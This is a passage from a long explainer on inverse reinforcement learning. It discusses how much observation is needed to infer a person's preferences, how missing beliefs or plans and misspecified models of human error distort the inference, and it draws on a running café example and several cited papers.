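If the observer assumes only that preferences vary smoothly with d continuous measurements (price, distance, temperature and so on), the squared error shrinks much more slowly, as N^(−2q/(2q+d)), where q measures the smoothness. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent, so a better method can't improve this rate without further assumptions. With q = 2, halving the unsquared error takes 8 times as much data for two measurements, 128 times as much for ten and about 4,100 times as much for twenty. A model with a fixed number of parameters needs only 4 times as much.

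These results require the person to take every available action with at least some minimum probability in every situation. The simplest version also assumes the transitions are known, and estimating them instead adds further errors.

### Guarantees from demonstrations alone

Lazzati and Metelli need no samples of the environment at all. They estimate the centroid of the compatible reward functions, which is their average under a weighting designed to favour no policy over another. For a person who always acts the same way in the same situation, the estimate is exactly right with probability 1 − δ once the number of demonstrated trajectories reaches

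log(V/δ) / p

where V is the number of states the person ever visits, and p is the probability that a single trajectory includes the rarest of them. With V = 1,024, δ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, about 100 trajectories are enough. Going from ten yes/no facts to twenty raises the logarithm only from 9.9 to 16.9.

Much of the growth in states still enters this result through p, because recording one more fact splits each situation in two, and the rarer half may turn up in far fewer trajectories. The guarantee also applies only to trajectories with at least as many steps as there are states. With 1,024 states and ten steps an evening, one trajectory would have to run for 103 evenings.

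Noise in the person's choices greatly increases the number of trajectories needed for the guarantee, because the observer has to estimate how often the person takes each action instead of just noting which one they take. For a Boltzmann-rational person who takes every action at least 10% of the time, with five actions, p = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the corresponding formula gives about 61 million trajectories, which is enough but probably far more than necessary.

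The method can need so few demonstrations partly because of what it recovers. For the consistent person, the centroid gives a reward of 1 to the action they took in each state they visited and 0 to every other action there, so it only records what they did. Like the reshaped reward in the café example, it would keep sending the café-goer to the near café during the closure. In Lazzati and Metelli's grid simulations, when the arrow actions were changed to move the agent in the opposite direction, planning with the centroid mostly repeated the demonstrated actions. The method of Belomestny and colleagues also uses a rule to choose a representative reward function, which may not be the person's own. A small sample complexity is therefore useful only if it applies to the quantity the planner needs.

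### Route choice in Google Maps

In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) used IRL to learn travellers' route preferences from more than 100 million recorded routes. The road network had hundreds of millions of states, and the reward model had 360 million parameters. The suggested route exactly matched the one the traveller took 16 to 24% more often than with the existing method.

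The worst-case formula would have ruled this out, because with 100 million states, S² alone is 10¹⁶, before accounting for the number of steps or the accuracy. But the formula mostly reflects the data needed to learn where actions lead, and a road map already supplies that, since turning left at a junction leads to the same street every time. Estimated travel time and road type also give the model a good starting point, because they explain much of route choice everywhere, and what the model learns about motorways in one city applies in others.

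Routing has other features that are just as helpful and harder to find in other problems. The traveller has told the program their destination, so it doesn't have to infer their goal. Millions of people travel on the same roads, and the model pools their trips as if they shared a reward function. Success is also measured by whether the model reproduces choices on the existing network, which is the easiest of the possible targets.

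A single café-goer supplies at most 365 evenings of data a year. The observer doesn't know in advance whether the person goes out for coffee, for company or to escape a noisy flat, and pooling their evenings with their neighbours' would assume that they all want the same things. The table above shows that a year of evenings is enough to estimate the size of one preference to within about 0.1, or the separate effects of two or three facts to within about 0.2.

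## Recording the circumstances, and why a full record is out of reach

The sample size estimates so far assume that the observer knows the circumstances of each choice, meaning what the person could do, what they knew and what they were pursuing. If the record omits a circumstance that affects the choice, watching for longer doesn't correct the inference and can make the observer more confident of a wrong answer.

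### A preference with the wrong sign

Suppose the person prefers the near café by 1 unit and beta is 1, as before. The near café is now open every evening, but it used to close without warning, so the person considers going there only if they have seen an online post saying it is open. They see the post on half of the evenings. On the other half, they assume the near café is shut and go to the far one.

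On evenings when they have seen the post, they choose the near café 73% of the time, so they are there on about 37% of all evenings. An observer who assumes they always knew the near café was open calculates its advantage as ln(0.37/0.63), or −0.55, which has the wrong sign. The standard error is 0.21 after 100 evenings and 0.07 after 1,000, so more data only narrows the estimate around −0.55. If the observer compares only "prefers near by 1" with "prefers far by 1", the odds in favour of the second, which is wrong, reach 100 to 1 after about 17 evenings on average.

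Adding the opening hours to the record changes nothing, because the café was open every evening. The observer needs to know whether the person had seen the post. On the evenings when they had seen it, the near café's share is 73%, which gives the correct advantage of 1. The other evenings contain no information about the preference, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 takes about 254 evenings instead of 127.

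The observer can't work out from the choices alone how often the person knew. Someone who always knows and prefers the far café by 0.55 goes to the near café on 37% of evenings. So does someone who knows 73% of the time and has no preference, or someone who knows 40% of the time and prefers the near café by 2.4. Observing more evenings would give a more precise estimate of the 37%, but it wouldn't show which of these three people the observer is watching.

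Economists have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares IRL with an economic method for inferring preferences from sequences of choices, and explains that behaviour alone cannot determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. With S states and A actions, even perfect knowledge of behaviour gives only S(A − 1) numbers. In the earlier example with 1,024 states and five actions, that is 4,096 numbers, but describing the person's beliefs about where each action leads takes more than five million.

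Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, uses the ultimatum game as an example. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, the other accepts or rejects the offer, and if the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people like fairness. Manski works out what six types of proposer would do, combining two sets of preferences (purely selfish, or caring equally about both payoffs) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six types offer exactly half, and two of those are purely selfish.

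The usual solution is to assume that people's beliefs are correct, which economists call rational expectations. Manski finds this generally implausible, because economists often can't work out the odds themselves, and the people they study face the same difficulties. Occasionally an observer can assume the reward instead and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game, so an observer can infer how they rate their chances from their choice of serve, given some restrictions on the form of the beliefs.

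Some omissions do less damage. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust describe, the person always takes the best option, and their choices look random only because they are aware of things the observer can't see, such as a craving for cake. If these hidden influences average zero for every option, follow a Gumbel distribution, and are unrelated from one evening to the next, the choices follow the Boltzmann formula exactly. So a planner can usually leave out passing influences that favour the near café about as often and as strongly as the far one. This doesn't apply to the belief that the near café is shut, which always favours the far one, or to a sore foot that lasts all winter.

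### Actions, information and plans

Steinhardt and Evans list three things an observer can get wrong about a person: the actions available to them, the information they had and their long-term plans.

If the observer wrongly thinks a person could have taken an action, IRL may conclude that the person strongly wanted to avoid it. Shops have this problem when a product sells out. In *Demand Estimation under Incomplete Product Availability*, Conlon and Mortimer (2013) used a wireless system on vending machines that recorded every four hours which products were available. They explain that sales of a sold-out product can understate how many people wanted it, while sales of its substitutes may go up. Recorded gaps in availability are useful, though, because they show what people buy instead. The near café's month-long closure was informative for the same reason.

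Someone also has to decide what counts as an action. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks an airline pilot and the pilot hits back by reflex. Whether the blow is evidence of the pilot's values depends on what went on in the pilot's mind beforehand, which a video can't show. Software that labels actions in videos has to count the blow as an action or leave it out, and either choice becomes an assumption of the inference.

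Observers can overestimate or underestimate how much a person knows. Someone who knows more than the observer thinks may look irrational while following a good plan, and someone who knows less may seem not to want a thing they failed to find. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who takes a drug that is widely known to be ineffective. The person may believe it works, may have picked up the wrong pill, or may want one of the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. IRL might also misinterpret forgetting, inferring that someone who keeps resetting a forgotten password intends to keep resetting it.

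One response is to infer beliefs and preferences together, as Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* for simulated people looking for somewhere to eat. In one example, a person takes a long route past a noodle shop, which is shut, and ends up at a vegetarian café. The best explanation is that they like noodles if they were confident the shop was open, but the route is no evidence about noodles if they didn't think it was. They might also have taken the detour to avoid a tempting doughnut shop. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the route, the people's top three explanations were also the model's. But the model still outputs several possible explanations, and choosing among them requires information about what the person knew.

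Long-term plans are the hardest of the three to recognise. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a dull task to reach an important goal on day 100. The theory that they enjoy dull tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A perfect account of the plan predicts all of them, but an account that has the right goal and wrongly includes two days off predicts only 98%. A method that selects for accuracy would choose the enjoyment theory over that flawed account. The enjoyment theory predicts that the person would carry on with the task even if a shortcut to the goal appeared. If the record ends on day 99, it lacks the only day on which the enjoyment theory and the perfect account differ.

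Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that in real life the details would reveal the plan, because people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. They call the objection reasonable but point out that a more faithful model doesn't always predict better. For example, language models that ignored grammatical structure had done better than models built around it.

### One person over time, or many people once

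To see a plan unfold, an observer needs panel data, which follow the same people over time. Data from internet services more often resemble repeated cross-sections, which capture different people at each point in time. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a candidate whose support rises by two points after a speech. Perhaps 2% of voters switched to her, or perhaps 6% switched to her and 4% switched away. Pollsters who ask different people each time can't tell which happened.

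Similarly, suppose half the residents of a street are in the near café on any given evening. Everyone may be alternating between the two cafés, or half the residents may never go to the far one. Data from one evening per resident fit both explanations, so the observer can tell which is true only by seeing the same residents again.

Paul Samuelson's original theory of revealed preference assumes that a researcher can watch one person choose under many combinations of prices and income. Manski notes that researchers rarely have such data and usually combine several people's choices, assuming that those people's preferences are alike in some respects.

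Companies such as Facebook and Google follow individuals for years, but mostly online. Steinhardt and Evans describe a student who goes online most days to read course notes and Wikipedia. The company probably has a log of the reading, but is less likely to have a record of the final exam, the passing grade or the internship it led to. Collecting more logs of this kind makes the problem worse, because they add to the evidence that the student likes reading course notes without recording why the student reads them.

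### Experiments with incomplete records

In *Data for IRL*, Wehner supports similar claims with experiments on two standard algorithms, maximum entropy IRL and maximum causal entropy IRL. Both search for rewards that explain the demonstrations while assuming as little else as possible about the behaviour. In the causal version, each choice may depend only on what has happened so far.

Wehner illustrates a false belief with a person who takes a long route because they don't know about a shortcut. If IRL assumes they knew about the shortcut, it may infer a reward somewhere along the long route. Short trajectories cause a different failure. In one small environment, an observer who sees only part of a journey can only narrow the reward's location down to six places.

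Missing features are the third problem. In Wehner's example, an agent has to fetch a key from one corner before it can open a chest in another. If the record doesn't include whether the agent has the key, the agent may cross the same square in opposite directions for no visible reason. Maximum entropy IRL placed a reward along the route and failed to capture the connection between the key and the chest. Maximum causal entropy IRL did much better, though Wehner notes that it doesn't solve the general problem of missing features. In this example, recording whether the agent has the key would be enough, but it would double the number of states.

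These examples show that the failures are possible, but not how large they are in real records. Hospital data give some idea. In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) begin with an imaginary dataset in which doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, IRL may infer that B is the better treatment and that doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. The researchers assume instead that the doctors are nearly always right. They fit one reward function to all the patients, then look for the smallest adjustments to it for individual patients that would make the recorded decisions look optimal.

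They applied this to intensive-care records with hourly data on 14 clinical variables. Ordinary IRL matched 63% of the treatment decisions, and IRL with the adjustments matched 89%. This improvement is weak evidence, because the method fits the adjustments to the same decisions it then explains, and it reached 90% even when the only recorded variable was time. The size of the adjustments is more informative. It averaged 5.6 with all the variables and 13.7 with time alone, so the clinical variables explain much, but far from all, of what the doctors did. Benac and colleagues suggest that the data may lack bedside assessments and facts about particular patients. Mistakes and disagreements among doctors could also account for the unexplained part, and the method can't separate these from missing information because it assumes near-optimal decisions.

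The method may be most useful in a pilot study. In a simulation of cancer treatment, the largest adjustments came in the months when ordinary IRL predicted badly. A planner could use the adjustments to find where the record needs more detail before paying for the full study.

### Values that vary

Wehner also argues that the nature of human values increases the amount of data needed. Values vary with context, so the data have to come from many contexts. In a debate about nuclear disarmament, for example, people's behaviour reveals how they weigh safety but not how they weigh freedom against it, which matters in a debate about Covid-19 measures. Values also change over time, so an observer has to keep collecting data. And they differ between people (Wehner compares a Silicon Valley programmer with an Indian farmer), so a record meant to represent many people has to include many kinds of people,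 although where people share values, data about one can partly inform inferences about another. Wehner describes these conclusions as armchair reasoning.

A commenter on the post replied that context didn't seem to be a crucial obstacle for IRL. They thought the central obstacles were that people plan badly and don't know everything the AI system knows.

The commenter seems to be right in principle. If the café-goer prefers the near café when alone and the far one with a friend, the observer can record whether the friend is there and add one parameter to the reward function. Enough evenings of both kinds will determine that parameter, whereas no number of evenings will reveal a hidden belief. But an observer with only one person to watch may run out of time. If the friend comes once a month, measuring the preference on those evenings to within 0.2 takes about 127 of them, or more than ten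 years.

By then the preference may have changed. Suppose it drifts at random, typically by 0.2 units over a month. Averaging over more past evenings reduces the sampling error but includes more evenings when the person wanted something slightly different. The last 107 evenings or so give the smallest typical error, about 0.3, while averaging over a whole year raises it to about 0.4. Giving recent evenings more weight helps only slightly. So if preferences drift at this speed, someone who observes one choice an evening can't reach the earlier target of 0.2, however many years they continue.

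### Why nobody can record everything

Rare situations and drifting preferences already rule out a complete record. Long plans add to the difficulty. A five-year plan produces only one outcome, and the observer may have to record all five years to learn what a single month of dull work was for.

Beliefs are a different kind of obstacle because nobody can observe them directly. Manski proposes asking people how likely they think various events are. Economists have increasingly done this in surveys since the early 1990s, for example by asking people for their chances of losing a job or becoming the victim of a crime. *Expectations Data in Structural Microeconomic Models* (Koşar and O'Dea, 2022) reviews how researchers use such answers in models of choice. The answers are imperfect evidence of what people believe. Manski discusses the concern that such questions may not reveal people's thinking,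 and suggests letting people give a range of probabilities when they are unsure. Asking about a belief can also change it, since a café-goer asked at half past six whether the near café is open may go and check.

People also revise their beliefs as they see how things turn out. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) aims to infer how a person's beliefs changed over time from records of their situations and actions, without the rewards they received and learned from. This means inferring much more than a single fixed set of preferences.

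A person's uncertainty can help an observer infer their preferences if the observer records what the person thought the chances were. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) makes this claim in its title. Suppose a visit to the near café is worth 1 unit more than a visit to the far one, but finding the near café closed leaves the person 3 units worse off than if they had gone straight to the far one. Then trying the near café is worthwhile only if the chance that it is open exceeds 75%. An observer who sees a perfectly rational person switch at 75% learns that a wasted trip is three times as bad as a successful one is good. The observer could not learn this from the person's choices if the person always knew whether the café was open.

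Recording also takes the person's time. Writing down the circumstances of ten choices a day, at a minute each, adds up to 61 hours a year. Recording everything automatically would save that time but would capture the friend across the table and everyone else in the café, who may not have agreed to it. Steinhardt and Evans note that it is uncommon for anyone to track a single person exhaustively over a long period, including offline. Intensive care comes closer to continuous recording than most settings, but the equipment there measures the patient, not what the doctor noticed or thought.

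### A minimum record for each choice

A planner who can't record everything must still record enough to rule out the errors described above. The following seems to be the minimum for each choice.

| What to record | Example | Likely error without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose, and when | The same code for the same person, with date and time | Mistaking differences between people for changes in one person |
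| The options available | Both cafés open, and the person free to go out | Treating the only option as the favourite |
| What the person believed about the options | "90% sure that the near café is open" | Mistaking ignorance for a preference |
| What the person tried to do, and whether they meant to | Set off for the near café, found it shut and walked on to the far one | Counting accidents and reflexes as preferences |
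| The purpose, and any plan it belongs to | Revising for an exam in June | Mistaking a means for an end |
| Context that might change the preference | With a friend, raining | Averaging over different preferences |
| The outcome, including anything that happened offline | Café full, left after ten minutes | Missing what the person learned and whether the plan succeeded |

Only the person can supply the beliefs and purposes, so these entries take the most effort to collect, but the person doesn't have to supply them every time. In the example of the online post, suppose the observer asks on 100 evenings, picked at random, whether the person thinks the near café is open. Data from these evenings alone give an estimate of the preference with a standard error of about 0.32. If the observer also has a long record of where the person went on the other evenings, the standard error falls to about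 0.24. Without that record, the observer would have to ask on about 175 evenings to do as well. The record can replace those 75 or so extra questions only if the person is just as well informed on the evenings when nobody asks.

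## Modelling how choices reflect preferences

Even a complete record of the circumstances would not show how the person turns preferences into choices. The Boltzmann formula contains only the product of beta and the advantage, so going to the near café on 73% of evenings fits a beta of 1 with an advantage of 1 unit, or a beta of 2 with an advantage of 0.5. It also fits a beta of −1 with an advantage of −1, which describes someone who prefers the far café and tends to choose what they like less.

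### Planners and rewards

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this difficulty is general. They use the word "planner" for the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer explains someone's behaviour by finding a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Mindermann and Armstrong show that, even if the observer knows the behaviour and the environment perfectly, for any behaviour and any reward function there is a planner that produces that behaviour from that reward function.

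The proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour regardless of the reward function. In the café example, this is a person who goes to the near café on 73% of evenings whatever they want, so they may love it, hate it or not care.

Watching the person in more environments helps with potential shaping but not necessarily here, because a planner can determine the behaviour in every environment. The possible harm is also large. Mindermann and Armstrong apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a program does on the person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the record.

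### Why simplicity doesn't help

The planner in that proof looks contrived, and people normally reject contrived explanations in favour of simple ones. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore ask whether a preference for simplicity would pick out the right pair. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the explanation. Their argument goes as follows:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
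2. A few extra instructions turn a description of the behaviour into a complete but useless explanation. For example, the person wants nothing and just behaves this way. Or the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do in each situation and 0 for anything else, and always takes the largest immediate reward.
3. These useless explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.
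4. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward leaves the behaviour unchanged, and also takes only a few instructions. Someone who competently pursues what they want is about as simple as someone who wants the reverse and reliably fails to get it.
5. The explanation that people would find reasonable is more complex than the useless ones, because it contains judgements about biases that the behaviour doesn't settle.

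The reward function that assigns 1 to whatever the person does has the same form as the centroid that Lazzati and Metelli's method gives for a consistent person.

Mindermann and Armstrong prove the first four steps for programming languages that can express these operations briefly. The fifth is a conjecture, which they support with the anchoring bias, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes how much they will pay for something. A reasonable explanation has to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument.

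The fifth step is the easiest to doubt, but the inference would fail even without it because the reversed explanation in step 4 would remain. Two explanations can be "about as simple" and still differ slightly in program length. If each extra bit halves an explanation's prior probability, a difference of ten bits means odds of about 1,000 to 1. However, which explanation those odds favour depends on the programming language, not on the person.

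Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that unlimited data would not solve the problem. He considers it an open problem to derive any reasonable account of what a person wants, even with unlimited computing power and a table of what the person would do after any possible sequence of experiences. A perfectly accurate model of behaviour only allows a program to imitate the person, mistakes included. To do better than the person, the program must identify which choices were mistakes, and predictive accuracy doesn't measure whether it has done so correctly. Christiano expects a model of human mistakes to be about as hard to write as a model of all human behaviour. He accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

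### What breaks the tie

People routinely infer what others want and often agree about it. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. An observer needs some of these too, and some are harder to supply than others.

Assuming that beta is positive requires no data and rules out the possibility that a person tends to choose what they like less. The assumption is probably safe for predicting which café someone likes. It is riskier for predicting what they would endorse on reflection, since someone who has resolved to give up cake may still eat it most evenings.

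To tell a beta of 1 from a beta of 2, the observer needs choices in which they already know how much better one option is. Suppose the person also chooses between offers that differ only in price, and the observer knows that the saving is worth 2 units to them. If the person's beta is 1, they take the cheaper offer 88% of the time, and about 60 of these choices are enough to estimate beta with a standard error of 0.2. Adding 127 evenings at the cafés lets the observer estimate the near café's advantage with a standard error of about 0.28. If the observer only needs to tell whether beta is 1 or −1, about three of these price choices are enough on average to reach odds of 100 to 1.

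So the data are easy to collect in this case, but the test also assumes that the saving is worth 2 units to this person and that they choose cafés as carefully as they choose prices. Asking them what they want doesn't avoid the problem entirely, because an answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume something about how people's answers relate to their preferences.

### Alice's nine days

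Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which the choice of planner changes the conclusion. Alice has nine days to complete a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or relax, which leaves it unchanged. If she works, she later receives a reward R, less a tiny penalty that grows with each day of delay. The observer wants to infer R. A perfectly rational person would do the work on the first day or never, but Alice relaxes for eight days and works on the ninth.

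Steinhardt and Evans first fit a model in which Alice chooses optimally apart from random noise of unknown size. After six days of relaxing, this model gives a very high probability that R is too small to make the work worthwhile, meaning that Alice doesn't care much about the paper. When she then does the work, the estimate of R returns to roughly where it was before the first day, because the whole sequence fits the model only if the noise is large. An observer using this model learns almost nothing about R from nine days, and would be worse off with a record of six days than with no record.

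The second model allows that Alice may be a hyperbolic discounter. In the standard form, something d days away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k varies from person to person. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5 and the reward arrives a day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25 to Alice. Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she puts it off, expecting to do it then. The next morning she faces the same comparison. On the last day her only alternative is to get nothing, so she works.

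With this model, the observer never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care about the paper. Steinhardt and Evans note that a longer deadline would widen the gap between the two models. Recording the same delay for longer would therefore not help an observer who had chosen the wrong model. A second task with a different deadline would be more informative, because a procrastinator's start time depends on the deadline, whereas someone who chooses optimally and without noise starts at once or not at all.

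### How much small modelling errors matter

Nobody has a perfect model of human choice, so a planner needs to know how much a small error in the model affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, finding that under certain conditions the inferred reward function improves as the model of the person improves.

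The two papers measure errors differently. Skalse and Abate compare how two reward functions rank all possible policies. They remove differences that never affect the ranking, such as those from potential shaping, and scale what remains to the same length. The resulting distance is 0 if the rankings are identical and at most 1. Their earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treated two reward functions as either equivalent or not, so small and large errors counted the same. Hong and colleagues use the squared difference between the reward functions' parameters.

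These measures can give opposite results. Suppose the person prefers the near café by 0.01 and the observer infers that they prefer the far one by 0.01. The squared difference is 0.0004, but Skalse and Abate's distance is 1 because the inferred ranking is reversed. If the near café's true advantage is 1 and the observer infers 10, the squared difference is 81 but Skalse and Abate's distance is 0.

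This explains Skalse and Abate's result that small changes in behaviour can correspond to almost the largest possible error in the reward. With a beta of 1, someone who prefers the near café by 0.01 goes there on 50.25% of evenings, and someone with the opposite preference goes there on 49.75%. Telling them apart at odds of 100 to 1 would take more than 90,000 evenings on average. But in this example the person loses only 0.01 units an evening from the error.

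By the same measure, assuming the wrong beta in the Boltzmann model does no harm, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. Errors about the environment are more serious. Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer's transition probabilities are even slightly wrong, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the inferred and true reward functions, where 180 degrees would mean opposite preferences.

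For example, suppose the near café is unexpectedly shut on 1% of evenings. One person prefers going there by 1 unit whether or not it turns out to be open. Another prefers it by 2 units when it is open, but is 98 units worse off going there when it is shut. The second person's preference also averages 1 unit (0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 98 = 1), so the two behave identically. An observer who thinks the café is shut on 2% of evenings must therefore infer the same reward for both. But if it were shut that often, the first person would still prefer it by 1 unit and the second would be indifferent (0.98 × 2 − 0.02 × 98 = 0), so the observer must be wrong about at least one of them.

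The same happens with the discount factor. If the person's discount factor is 0.98 and the observer assumes 0.99, shaping that makes no difference to the person leaves a remainder of 0.01 × Φ(s′) in the observer's calculation, where Φ is the potential. A large enough Φ can make this remainder arbitrarily large.

Both examples need very large rewards that almost cancel out. An observer who can rule out such rewards can limit the damage. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but warn that the restricted set must contain the true reward.

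### The conditions for a better result

Hong and colleagues first prove that, for tasks with continuous actions such as steering, an arbitrarily small error in the model of a person's behaviour can lead to an error in the inferred reward of more than half the largest possible squared difference. Their proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice.

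Their positive result requires a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that raising the reward of an option never makes the person less inclined to choose it, and that behaviour always responds to a change in the reward. Under this condition,

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × model error

The model error measures how far the model's predicted choices are from the person's real ones. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over the situations the person encounters. The constant c measures how strongly behaviour responds to the reward.

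In the café example, suppose the observer knows that beta is 1 and that the advantage is between −3 and 3. The true advantage is 1, so the model predicts that the person chooses the near café on 73% of evenings, but they actually choose it on 70%. If the person's real choice rule also meets the condition, the bound limits the typical error to 0.33. With unlimited data, the actual error would be 0.15. But if the observer allows advantages of up to 10 in either direction, the limit rises to about 10, which is too high to be useful. Strong preferences weaken the bound because someone who already chooses the near café almost every evening hardly changes their behaviour when the preference gets stronger.

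Hong and colleagues also bound the model error from false beliefs about the environment or from the wrong discount factor. The bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants are large. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 3.6 nats, while the three-point error in the café example is 0.0024 nats.

They tested the prediction on three grid mazes, with simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and on Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. In each case, the inferred reward tended to be more accurate when the model of the person was more accurate. They then collected Lunar Lander demonstrations from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate these demonstrations and treated its behaviour as the true human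 policy. As they moved their model from near-optimal play towards this policy, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved.

This is encouraging but limited evidence about people. The only unknown was a single number, the position of the pad, and the researchers improved the model by mixing in the policy it was supposed to match. A real observer does not have that policy, and could make a model more accurate in one respect while leaving a more harmful error in place.

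The two sets of results are compatible because Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume bounded rewards, a single best-fitting reward function and log-concavity. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best fit and that the log-concavity condition is opaque. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails. Their more optimistic result seems usable for a planner when the reward function has a few bounded parameters and the data identify them. Otherwise, a small error in the model could be serious, and checking how well the model fits the recorded choices wouldn't reveal it.

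### Writing a richer model by hand

One remedy is to add the missing biases to the model, as Steinhardt and Evans did for Alice. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a general framework for this. It models separately how a person turns observations into beliefs and beliefs into actions, and either step can be faulty. Its main example has parameters for how flexible a person's decisions are, how optimistic their beliefs are and how well they tolerate surprise. The paper compares it with 13 existing classes of model on nine features, such as whether the person can have a mistaken view of the environment, and none of the 13 has more than five.

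The extra data are mostly more demonstrations under more varied conditions, since each added parameter must be estimated. But demonstrations alone can't determine both the biases and the preferences. Jarrett and colleagues distinguish between factors the analyst specifies and those the analyst learns from behaviour. If the analyst specifies what the person is trying to achieve, the analyst can learn from the demonstrations how the person falls short of it. This is useful for studying how doctors make decisions when everyone agrees on the aim of treatment, but less so when the aim is what the analyst wants to learn.

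### Learning biases from known rewards

Another remedy is to learn how people depart from optimal behaviour in tasks where the reward is known, then use that to infer the reward in tasks where it is unknown. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this with a neural network that imitates a planning procedure. According to Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) in *Supervised Reward Inference*, the network first learns to predict behaviour from known reward functions. For a new task, the method then searches for a reward function that makes the network reproduce the observed behaviour. It needs the person's complete policy for the new task, and nobody has extended it to continuous environments. Shah and colleagues also tried to learn biases without known rewards, by assuming that people are close to optimal. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning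 biases without prior knowledge is difficult.

Schwarzer and colleagues leave out the planner. They train a neural network to map a set of demonstrations directly to a reward for each state, using tasks for which they know the correct rewards. They prove that the network's estimates approach the best possible ones as the training data grow, provided that the training tasks come from the same distribution as the later ones and the network is flexible enough.

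They tested this on a simulated robot arm. In one test, the arm had to reach a goal, but every demonstration circled a wrong position that depended on the goal in a consistent way. The table gives the average progress of the resulting policies, where 0 means no closer to the goal than at the start and 1 means at the goal.

| Tasks with known rewards | 100 labelled states per task | 1,000 per task | 10,000 per task |
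|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Training with the true reward gave 0.96. Three standard imitation methods all scored below zero, which means they moved the arm away from the goal. The number of different tasks mattered more than the total number of labels. Policies did better with 1,280 tasks and 100 labels each, or 128,000 labels in total, than with 80 tasks and 800,000 labels in total. Tasks in which the arm had to pick up an object and move it needed more data. Policies for these tasks scored 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labels each, and 0.77 with 320 tasks and 1,000 labels each.

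The demonstrators were all programs, and the researchers could compute as many correct labels as they wanted. For people's own goals, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest using human labels or estimates from speech and facial expressions, but these would introduce errors. Even when the labels are correct, someone who is careful in an assigned task may not be as careful in daily life. The labelled states also have to cover everywhere the program might go. When they didn't, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that a program could exploit.

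### Limiting mistakes without describing them

Kim and colleagues propose intersecting feasible sets. This method needs only a stated limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best possible behaviour, without a model of how people make mistakes.

For example, someone who chooses the near café on 73% of evenings loses, on average, 27% of the difference in value between the cafés if the near one is better, and 73% of it if the far one is. With a declared limit on this loss of 0.3 units an evening, the near café could be better by up to 1.1 units, or the far one by up to 0.4. Observing this person for more evenings would not settle which café they prefer. If a second person with the same preferences chose the near café on 95% of evenings and lost at most 0.1 units an evening, the far café could be better by at most about 0.1 units.

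A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward, while a very loose one excludes almost nothing. If the near café is better by 1, the first person loses 0.27 units an evening, so a limit of 0.2 would be too tight. Kim and colleagues prove that a new demonstrator is certain to narrow the set if their limit is below a/n, where a is the share of their time spent on combinations of situation and action that nobody has demonstrated before, and n is the number of combinations already covered. With a = 20% and n = 100, this guarantee requires a limit below 0.002, on a scale where all the rewards add up to 1. They also construct datasets on which two common alternatives, maximum entropy IRL and learning from ranked demonstrations, keep a fixed error while the guaranteed error of their own method becomes arbitrarily small.

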